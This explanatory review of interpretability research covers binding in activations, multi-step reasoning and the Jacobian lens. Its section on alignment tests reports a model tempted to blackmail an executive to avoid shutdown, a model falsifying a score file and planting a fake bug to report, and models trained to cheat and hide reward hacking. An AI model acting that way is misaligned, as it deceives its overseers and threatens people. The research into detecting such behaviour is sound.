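In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy tested how closely this formula matches real activations. They generated sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), they saved the activation at the final full stop. They also used three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They adjusted the filler vectors, role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output was as close as possible to the saved vectors.

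The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and over 60% in the language models' vectors. The second figure may be lower because language models aren't trained to summarise a sentence in the activation at its full stop. Small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers still produced the right list 99.97% of the time when their internal vector was replaced with the formula's output.

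One fitted formula reproduces several of the tools from earlier sections:

- Additive analogies: two sentences that differ only in their subject differ by *A*ₛ times the difference between the two words. All other terms cancel, so this step is the same whatever the verb and object are.
- Linear probes: to read the subject, we undo *W*, unbind with the subject's probe vector and compare the result with the filler vectors. Each step is linear, so together they form a linear probe. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones.
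- Activation patching: in "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", replacing an activation with one from the same text about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Adding the difference that the formula predicts had almost exactly the same effect at every layer and position, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

These results show that the activations are close to a sum with one term per word and role, but they are weaker evidence about whether the terms share parts. A code with unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would also give exact analogies, because the unchanged terms would still cancel. The fitted formula could imitate such a code. In the patching experiments, the filler vectors had 128 entries and there were only 82 words, so *W* could have assigned any vector to each word in each role.

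Testing the formula on pairs missing from the fitting data separates the two possibilities, because the formula could not predict them if each pair had its own unrelated vector. Zhang and McCoy report that it did predict such pairs in an exploratory experiment. McCoy and colleagues found the same when they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject and tested it on sentences in which it was. They also edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which is better evidence for reusable parts.

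The researchers chose the fillers and roles in these experiments themselves. Zhang and McCoy's sentences also all have the same structure, so they don't show how many roles ordinary prose would need. Some models may not bind this way at all. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study that looked for such mechanisms in CLIP, the image and caption model whose phrase vectors are often close to plain sums, and got largely negative results.

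### Matching labels at different positions

A transformer has one activation per token, so it can keep the parts of a sentence at different positions and mark which of them belong together, instead of packing the whole sentence into one vector. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open models. In one of their examples, the model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and is asked which city Bob lives in. The model can't have learned this pairing in training, so its activations must contain it.

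They proposed that the model adds a binding ID to the activation at each name and each country. For the second pair, this gives:

activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name ID 2

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country ID 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his. The ID depends on the pair's position in the text, not its content, so the second pair in a different text would get the same ID.

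Feng and Steinhardt could not isolate the ID vectors, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the two IDs and make the model answer "Bangkok" for Alice. They did the same for names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that the original text supports:

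| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes with random vectors of equal length | 97% to 98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most informative because the second swap undoes the first, as it should if the model only compares labels. If the swaps merely damaged the activations, two would do more damage than one.

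Weighted sums of the ID differences also worked as IDs, and the model confused two pairs when their IDs were close together. The IDs also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs of names and countries, IDs estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for IDs from the same task and 31% for random vectors (guessing gives 33%). The mechanism was clearer in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

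If this account is right, the activation at "Thailand" records that Thailand belongs to the second pair but contains nothing about Bob that affects the answer. A probe on that activation can find the country and the ID but not the resident, so a researcher has to compare two activations to find out who lives there.

### Reading whole statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that uses a model's activations to identify which property belongs to which thing. From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The tool first applies ordinary probes to each token to find the names and occupations, then pairs a name with an occupation if their binding information matches. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this second step as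 a matrix that sends two activations to nearly the same point when they belong together.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes still worked on the same content rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They also stayed accurate when the model's answers departed from the text because of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), backdoors (planted behaviour that a trigger sets off) or gender bias. In a typical test for bias, the text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada female. A model that relies on stereotypes would call the CEO a man, even if its activations pair "CEO" with "female".

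The method assumes a fixed list of properties and possible values, so it can't detect a relation that the researchers did not include. It does show that a model can represent the right pairing and still give the wrong answer, but it doesn't establish whether the model then knows the right answer.

### Several ways to find the right pair

Feng and Steinhardt used texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that a pair's place in the list is then not enough to retrieve it. They distinguished three kinds of information that a model could use to answer a question such as "What does Ann love?":

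- Positional information is the place of the pair in the list, such as "second".
- Lexical information is the word in the question, "Ann", which leads to the pair that contains it.
- Reflexive information is a pointer to the answer word itself, such as "pie".

A model needs the third to answer questions in the other direction, such as "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". The activation at "Tim" can't carry information from "tea", because "tea" comes later, so the model has to get a pointer to "Tim" from a later position and follow it back.

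To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts:

1. "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
2. "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They saved the activation at the last position of the second text, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and pasted it into the run on the first text. If the activation carries "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the first text. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the activation has no effect, the answer remains "tea". An activation that already contains the final answer would also produce "pie", so they ruled out that possibility with another experiment.

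In Gemma-2-2B with 20 pairs, the positional information determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs near the right place, which suggests that the model represents middle positions only roughly. The lexical and reflexive information made up for much of this imprecision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combines all three kinds of information had 95% agreement with the models' next-word probabilities.

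These results are compatible with another finding by Feng and Steinhardt, that binding does not depend on position in the text, because the positional mechanism uses the order of the pairs. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the finished activations to other places in the text, the model's answers hardly changed. The moved activations still carried the IDs they had received when the model first read the text, and those IDs depend on the order of the pairs.

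### A grid of entities and relations

When each person has several properties, the order of the pairs is not enough to find the right one. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its label is (2, 2), while Austin's is (2, 1).

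Dai and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts both numbers from the activations at the cities and other attributes. They used partial least squares, which finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the labels. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough. When they plotted the activations along the top two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with the person changing in one direction and the relation in the other. Each combination of person and relation has its own region, which they call a cell. In such a grid, the two labels combine by addition, so the step from the first relation to the second is about the same for Sean and Jose.

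They then tested whether the model uses the grid. Their question was "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which doesn't name the relation, so the model could not find the answer by matching the words "living in". They made three kinds of changes:

- They moved an attribute's activation to 10,000 points across the grid. The model's score for that attribute as the answer was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance.
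- They shifted the relation label by one in the activation at the example answer ("Perm" in this question). The score for the original answer fell, and the score for the answer in the next cell rose.
- They perturbed activations along the grid directions, which sharply reduced accuracy. Equivalent changes along random directions had little or no effect.

The grid's position varies with the kind of text. A regression fitted to one domain often did poorly on another, but it did better once Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by a constant vector. This is weak evidence of a common structure, because their formula computes the shift for each cell from that cell's average activations in the two domains, which aligns the cells almost by construction. Their tests within a domain are better evidence. The labels remained readable after they removed some attributes or shuffled the attributes'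 order, and across 13 different arrangements of people and relations.

The grid also helps with monitoring. On the gender-bias texts, it identified the right person with 95% accuracy when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when the text contradicted it, better than the average for propositional probes. However, the main experiments all used generated text. On a standard set of real documents, the method worked only when the passages resembled the training examples.

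### When the facts change

In all these texts, each fact stays true throughout, but many other texts describe changes, such as a key moving from a chest to someone's pocket. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) found that probes could recover such changes from the activations of two older models, BART and T5. In a text adventure game, the probes got every fact right for 95% to 97% of entities, compared with at most 82% for baselines without a pretrained model. For stories about beakers of coloured liquid, the corresponding figures were about 75% and 65%, and the probes were right about all the beakers at once in only 8% to 14% of cases.

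*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models keep such a record up to date as they read. Each text describes objects in seven boxes ("the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1"), then adds, removes or moves some of them, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". At this last position, linear probes predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other linear probes, trained to predict which box each object was in, were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. These figures are for CodeLlama-13B.

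A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that information is missing, as the earlier example of two concepts in one dimension showed. But other tests supported the same conclusion. The activations at the sentences that describe a change did not contain the new contents of the boxes. At the last position, the state before a change did not appear in earlier layers than the state after it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once it knows which box the question is about, rather than updating a record step by step.

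This differs from the Othello network, which represented the whole board and had to predict a legal move at every turn. The models that Tang and colleagues studied only have to continue the text, which contains no question about Box 1 until the end. The type of model may partly explain the difference from the 2021 result. BART and T5 process the whole input before they write, so the activation at the first mention of a beaker can contain changes from later sentences. CodeLlama, like other models that read from left to right, computes that activation only from the text up to that point.

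Adding an object works much like the binding in earlier experiments, as it uses the same part of the activation to pass on its place in the text. Removing one works differently. The model marks the word itself, for example "hat", with a "remove tag" that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one that lost it. This shortcut is harmless if each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted from it that models would fail in cases the usual test does not include, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object:

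| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two rows. It helped less in the third, where the model also has to put the two steps in order. Evidence for a mechanism is much stronger when it can be used to predict new errors and find ways to repair them than when it only fits known behaviour. Larger models may rely less on the shortcut, given Llama's 1% in the last row, but the first row shows that size does not eliminate it.

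### Duplicate vectors and missing relations

Binding also affects what researchers find when they search activations for concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a search could find duplicate vectors for one concept and could miss relations. They call their arguments conjectural, and often work with idealised models. Suppose a layer represents an ordered pair of words as *x* + *Ay*, where *A* is a fixed random matrix. If *x* and *y* are each sparse sums of the same 1,000 concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder will find 2,000 vectors, because it will list each concept vector *v* and its transformed copy *Av*, which Wattenberg and Viégas call an echo feature. A list of three words would produce three vectors for each concept. If the model binds by tensor products, there could be one vector for each pair of concepts, a million in total.

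Existing dictionaries show some signs of this. A sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 had separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions, though other mechanisms could explain this too. Zhang and McCoy found a good match between the features of sparse autoencoders and word-role pairs such as "actor as subject", but their measure can't establish that echoes exist. A single feature for "actor" in any role would also score about 99%, since few of the other sentences contain an actor. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing for echoes more directly by looking for one matrix that maps many features in the dictionary to their duplicates.

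When a model has duplicate vectors for a concept, a vector that predicts the model's behaviour well may not control it well. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to each token's activation. Let "toxic" be *v* = (1, 0) and its copy *Av* = (0, 1). If "and" follows a toxic word, the activation at the toxic word contains (1, 0) and the activation at "and" contains (0, 1). If a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless word like "and", the probe vector will be (0, 1), and it may predict toxic replies well. But subtracting (0, 1) from the activations leaves the 1 in the first entry, and if later layers mostly use that entry, the model will remain toxic. The best steering vector would be a mixture of *v* and *Av*, with weights that the researcher can only find by experiment.

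This example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas cite four studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. The difference between probe vectors and representation vectors could also explain this gap, even if there were no duplicates. Tang and colleagues found a related case. Their probes recognised removed objects more accurately from the activation at the box number than from the one at the object's name, but erasing the information brought the object back only when done at the object's name.

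A dictionary of concepts can also miss relations. A sparse autoencoder may learn "inspiring" and "architecture" because each is common, but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare. Binding IDs are even harder to find, because they refer to other parts of the text and not to anything in the world. Wattenberg and Viégas worried that the IDs might be effectively random, in which case neither a sparse autoencoder nor an ordinary probe would find a pattern.

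The grid that Dai and colleagues found makes this less likely, at least for short, orderly texts, because the labels follow the order of the people and relations and a linear regression can recover them. A sparse autoencoder might therefore learn a feature for "belongs to the second person". But that feature would be active for Thailand in one text and Berlin in another, and would never show who the second person is. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on the differences between activations at two positions instead, since a difference may reveal a relation that neither activation contains.

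## Chaining one fact to the next

If a text states where Bob lives, binding is enough to find his city. Other questions need two lookups, with the second starting from the result of the first. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to find that Dallas is in Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this two-step or two-hop inference. If *g* maps a city to its state and *h* maps a state to its capital, the answer is *h*(*g*(Dallas)).

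A model that writes out its reasoning can split this question into two easy ones. It first writes that Dallas is in Texas, and then only has to recall the capital of Texas. Without written reasoning, it has to do both steps in the single pass through its layers that produces the next word.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the model took both steps. "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur in the same texts, so a model could learn to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without representing Texas. Researchers therefore either look for the middle fact in the activations and test whether the answer depends on it, or use facts that don't allow this shortcut.

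### Why the order of the steps matters

According to the account of fact recall described earlier, MLP layers add many attributes to the activation at an entity's name, and attention heads in later layers retrieve the one needed to answer the question. Suppose that in a model with 40 layers, the neurons that respond to Texas and add "the capital is Austin" are in layer 10. If the text contains the word "Texas", the activation at that word already represents Texas when it reaches layer 10, so these neurons add the capital and later layers can extract it.

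If the text contains only "the state containing Dallas", the model first has to extract Texas from the activation at "Dallas". If this happens in layer 20, it is too late for layer 10 to add the capital, because an activation goes through each layer only once. The model has stored both facts but can't combine them. For a similar reason, one can't simply apply two of Hernandez and colleagues' linear relation maps in a row, since each map takes its input from a middle layer and gives its output after the final one.

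The model can still answer if it finds Texas before layer 10, or if it has stored the capital again in a layer after 20. Training favors storing this second copy only if the capital of Texas often comes up in such indirect ways. If the model writes "Texas" down, it avoids the problem because the next pass starts at the first layer, with Texas as an ordinary token.

### Evidence from 2023 to 2026

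Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they checked whether mentioning this song instead of another strengthened the signal for "Stevie Wonder" in the model's activations. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that signal led the model to make better use of its knowledge of Stevie Wonder's mother. For some types of relation, more than 80% of the prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, the evidence was strong for the first step and only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

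*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) offered an explanation. It found that models identify the middle entity in early layers and only then look up the answer in later layers, which may lack the fact they need. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there, so that the information about the middle entity could pass through the layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one such copy led to the right answer. This is a generous measure because only one choice of layers has to work, but it shows that the models often contained the fact and started looking it up too late.

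Combining facts that a model learned separately is a harder test. Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rules out both memorised answers and shortcuts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is clear evidence of two-step inference, but they failed to combine two invented facts. This failure may partly come from the artificial training. Invented facts occur in only a few contexts, while real facts occur in many, which could lead the model to store real facts in several layers.

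*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Models reliably answered new two-step questions if the second step stayed within what they had seen in training, but failed if it did not, even when they knew both facts. We would expect this if training creates the late copy of a fact only when it is needed. The paper proposes a looped model, which goes through the same layers more than once, so that an early copy of a fact can also be used for the second step.

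Allen-Zhu and Li had described a more general version of the problem in 2023. They trained models on invented biographies until the models could reliably state a person's details. The models still struggled with questions such as whether someone was born in an even month, unless they wrote down the month first, both in training and when answering. This is also a two-step inference, with the month as the middle fact. The models almost always failed to name a person with a given attribute, as in the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li considered these weaknesses inherent to language models, but the results on real facts suggest that they depend a good deal on how and how often the facts appeared in a model's training data.

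### How many steps models manage in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how far models get without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), from the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, gives models all the facts in the prompt. In the one-step version, the prompt states a person's birth year directly, and the model only has to look it up. In the two-step version, the model must first follow a link in the text to find the year. Almost all the models scored about 33% on the two-step version, the same as guessing. Only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

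In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, including models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata. Finding the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, for example, takes two facts. To prevent shortcuts, they removed every chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in the database. They also tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it had answered correctly.

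When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 other chains, the three main models were right on every two-step chain and on at least 94% of three-step chains. On six-step chains, Kimi was right 29% of the time, and the other two did no better than chance. When the models had to recall the facts, they were right on 37% to 64% of two-step chains and on at most 12% of chains of four or more steps. A later section discusses whether a model knows a conclusion that it could draw but doesn't.

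The layer explanation fits the gap between facts in the prompt and facts in memory. If the prompt includes the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, a later layer can find it by attention once the model has identified Texas, without needing the MLP neurons that store the fact. Each step would still take several layers, which may be why models also fail on long chains in the prompt.

Models can still fail to chain facts when the prompt contains all of them. In another test by Detkov and colleagues, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, and the models had to name a node exactly two connections away from a given one. They named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations, because a node has several neighbours and the model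 has to exclude those that are also directly connected to the starting node.

### The Dallas circuit

These benchmarks count right answers, but Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, gets from Dallas to the capital of its state, Austin. They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of interpretable features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and drew a graph of which features activated others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for "capital", these activated features that make the model more likely to write "Austin".

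They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta". The model was therefore using its representation of Texas to find the capital. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut. This account covers only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

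It is less clear that models generally work through the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) pasted activations into a different prompt, where the model put their content into words. On four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the question's last token around layer 4 on average, but the first middle entity became readable only around layer 19. On two-step questions the difference was small, and in GPT-J the middle entity became readable slightly before the answer. An answer that is readable early might be only a loose association, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have to change the readable entities to find out which ones the model uses.

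### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this on a larger scale. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Adding the direction for "spider" to an activation should make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text. They compute the lens as follows:

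1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. For an activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, compute the Jacobian of the activations near the end of the model, at position *t* and at every later position.
3. Average these matrices over all positions and passages. The result is one matrix *J*ₗ for each layer, with *d* rows and *d* columns.
4. To read an activation *h*, multiply it by *J*ₗ, normalise the result and apply the unembedding. This gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

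Averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. A representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but across 1,000 unrelated passages, its most consistent effect should be to make "spider" and related words more likely. Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but over examples of a single relation, so their average kept that relation's effect on an entity.

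An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to an activation from a middle layer, which is equivalent to setting *J*ₗ to the identity matrix. It works well in later layers, but earlier layers use different coordinates, so the readings there are often meaningless. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer from the start, which is a disadvantage when looking for unstated middle steps. When the model has to name the colour of a planet that the prompt only describes, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". (Layer numbers here run from 0 to 100, whatever the model's depth.) The Jacobian lens recovered known middle steps better than both other methods on six sets of prompts, and needed only about ten passages to do so.

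### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so the lens vectors can add up to any activation in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most *k* lens vectors with positive weights, where *k* is usually no more than 25. The J-space isn't a subspace, since the sum of two activations in it may need up to 50 vectors. Any activation then splits into the closest point in the J-space and a remainder.

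In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once and account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Many of these vectors stand for related words, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of the words at any comma, and one or two in any single layer.

The experiments often swap one concept for another. The researchers calculate how much of each concept's lens vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. Simply subtracting one vector and adding the other would disturb the readings, because the vectors overlap. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0) and "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), the vectors used earlier for "cat" and "happy". The activation (2.6, 0.8) contains 2 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". After the swap, it contains 1 of "spider" and 2 of "ant",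 which is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

The lens uses the same vector to measure a concept and to add it. The directions for measuring and adding a concept can differ, so checking whether swaps work tests the method.

### Swapping the middle step

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is prominent in the lens readings from the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. In another example, the model continued a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The readings at the start of the second line showed "fight", the planned rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the last two words of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light".

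On 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle fact for a random one from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap worked best about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer. That makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly, as it could if the vector for "spider" already contained some "8".

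A second test asked how much of the effect belongs to the J-space. The researchers found the direction for each middle concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracting the average over all the middle concepts. They then split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swaps on 90 questions:

| Swapped part | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that changed to match |
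|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | not applicable | 60% |
| J-space part of the direction | about 10% to 15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85% to 90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | about 85% to 90% | 6% |

So most of what a probe for "spider" would measure has little effect on the answer. The drop from 28% to 6% indicates that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to put the new concept into the J-space.

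The lens can also show longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the reading at the last position gave 21, then 42, then 49, in the order the calculation requires. This differs from the early answers in *Layer-Order Inversion*, possibly because sums probably offer fewer shortcuts than questions about well-known people and places.

### One concept for several questions

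If the model uses a common representation of France for every kind of question, one edit to it should change the answers to all of them. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example with four prompts about France. The same edit in each, replacing the representation of France with that of China, made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that the edit could have changed only one of these answers if each kind of question relied on its own copy of "France".

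This is too strong, since one vector could overlap with several separate copies, like the duplicate vectors that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. The swap was also less reliable in the larger experiment than in the example. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Success depended on how strongly the original concept appeared in the lens readings, so the model may represent numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture. The results show that different computations often read the same vector, but not that they always do.

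### What suppressing the J-space impairs

To find out which tasks need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They did not remove vectors for words the unaltered model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near the maximum to near zero under the heaviest suppression.

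Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given passage. It did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. It also got worse at trivia questions, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's summary that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Its performance on mathematical word problems held up much better when it could write out the steps, as one would expect if writing replaces work otherwise done in the J-space.

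A model can use the same information through the J-space for one task and without it for another. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, the model kept track of line lengths well enough to break lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked for the length. A concept missing from the lens readings may therefore still affect what the model does.

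Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between flexible and automatic tasks. They admit they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they define "automatic" partly as not depending on it.

### Unspoken words in alignment tests

Because the readings include words that the model doesn't write, the researchers also applied the lens to tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readings included "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the scenario, which suggests the model had recognised it as a test.

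The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for about 30 words related to tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it mentioned in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, but in most runs without these vectors it still refused on ethical grounds.

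During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values. In another case, it failed to find a bug in a program, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it made this decision, and "fake" while it added the bug.

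The researchers also tested two models that their colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave:

- One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readings at the start of its answers, and almost never in those of a normal model. They were already common after the model had only read documents about cheating, before it had practised any.
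- The other had learned to please the biases of the system that scored its answers and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even for questions such as 17 times 23, but not in those of a normal model. The logit lens found neither word.

In these two cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could choose which words to count. An auditor who does not know the hidden aim would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words like "assistant" and "chat". The word "fake" is also ambiguous, since it probably referred to the emails in the blackmail scenario and to the model's own action in the case of the inserted bug. The lens lists active concepts without showing how they are bound together, so it can't distinguish "this is fake" from "I am faking this". Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for selecting transcripts for people to examine, and do not claim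 that it would catch every harmful plan. A model could have practised a harmful behaviour so much that the behaviour no longer goes through the J-space.

### Outside commentary and the lens's limits

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from several outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the research. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory that the research takes as its model. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a version of the theory that researchers can test by direct intervention. They also stress that a language model differs from a brain, for example because it lacks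 a body and lasting memories.

Their most specific objection was that the paper's draft had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from around layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. They measured this without the lens, so it is also evidence that the J-space's start at about this depth reflects the model and not only the method.

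In an early replication, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the findings on an open model for the commentary. In another, *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, applied the lens to Google's small Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article also notes that words with several meanings, fragments of words and the same word in different languages make the readings redundant or ambiguous.

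In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. Some readings in later layers make no sense to them either. Each vector stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept without a short name may be spread over many weak readings or not appear at all. The researchers have begun to derive vectors for longer phrases. They also found that some sparse autoencoder features affect the next layer more strongly than the lens vectors do, which suggests that the model's directions don't always correspond to single words.

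## Concepts that are not a single direction

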